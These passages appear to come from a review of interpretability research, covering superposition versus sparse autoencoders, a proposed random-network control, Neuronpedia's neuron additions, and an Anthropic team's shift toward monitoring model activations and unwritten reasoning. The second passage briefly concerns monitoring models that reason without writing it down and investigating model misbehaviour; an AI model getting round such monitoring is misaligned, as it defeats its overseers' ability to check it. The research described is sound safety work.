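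Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, maintain that there is ample evidence for superposition. Cammarata's percentages also need the kind of control that Korznikov and colleagues applied to SAEs. People who look hard for one idea behind a neuron's examples will often find one, and repeating the procedure on a randomly initialised network would show how often that happens by chance. If the result holds up, researchers could start from neurons for some questions, which would take less compute than training a dictionary. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring the insides of models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November.

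Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses on decomposing networks completely into interpretable parts, the goal that made SAEs prominent (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that the model does not write down. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.
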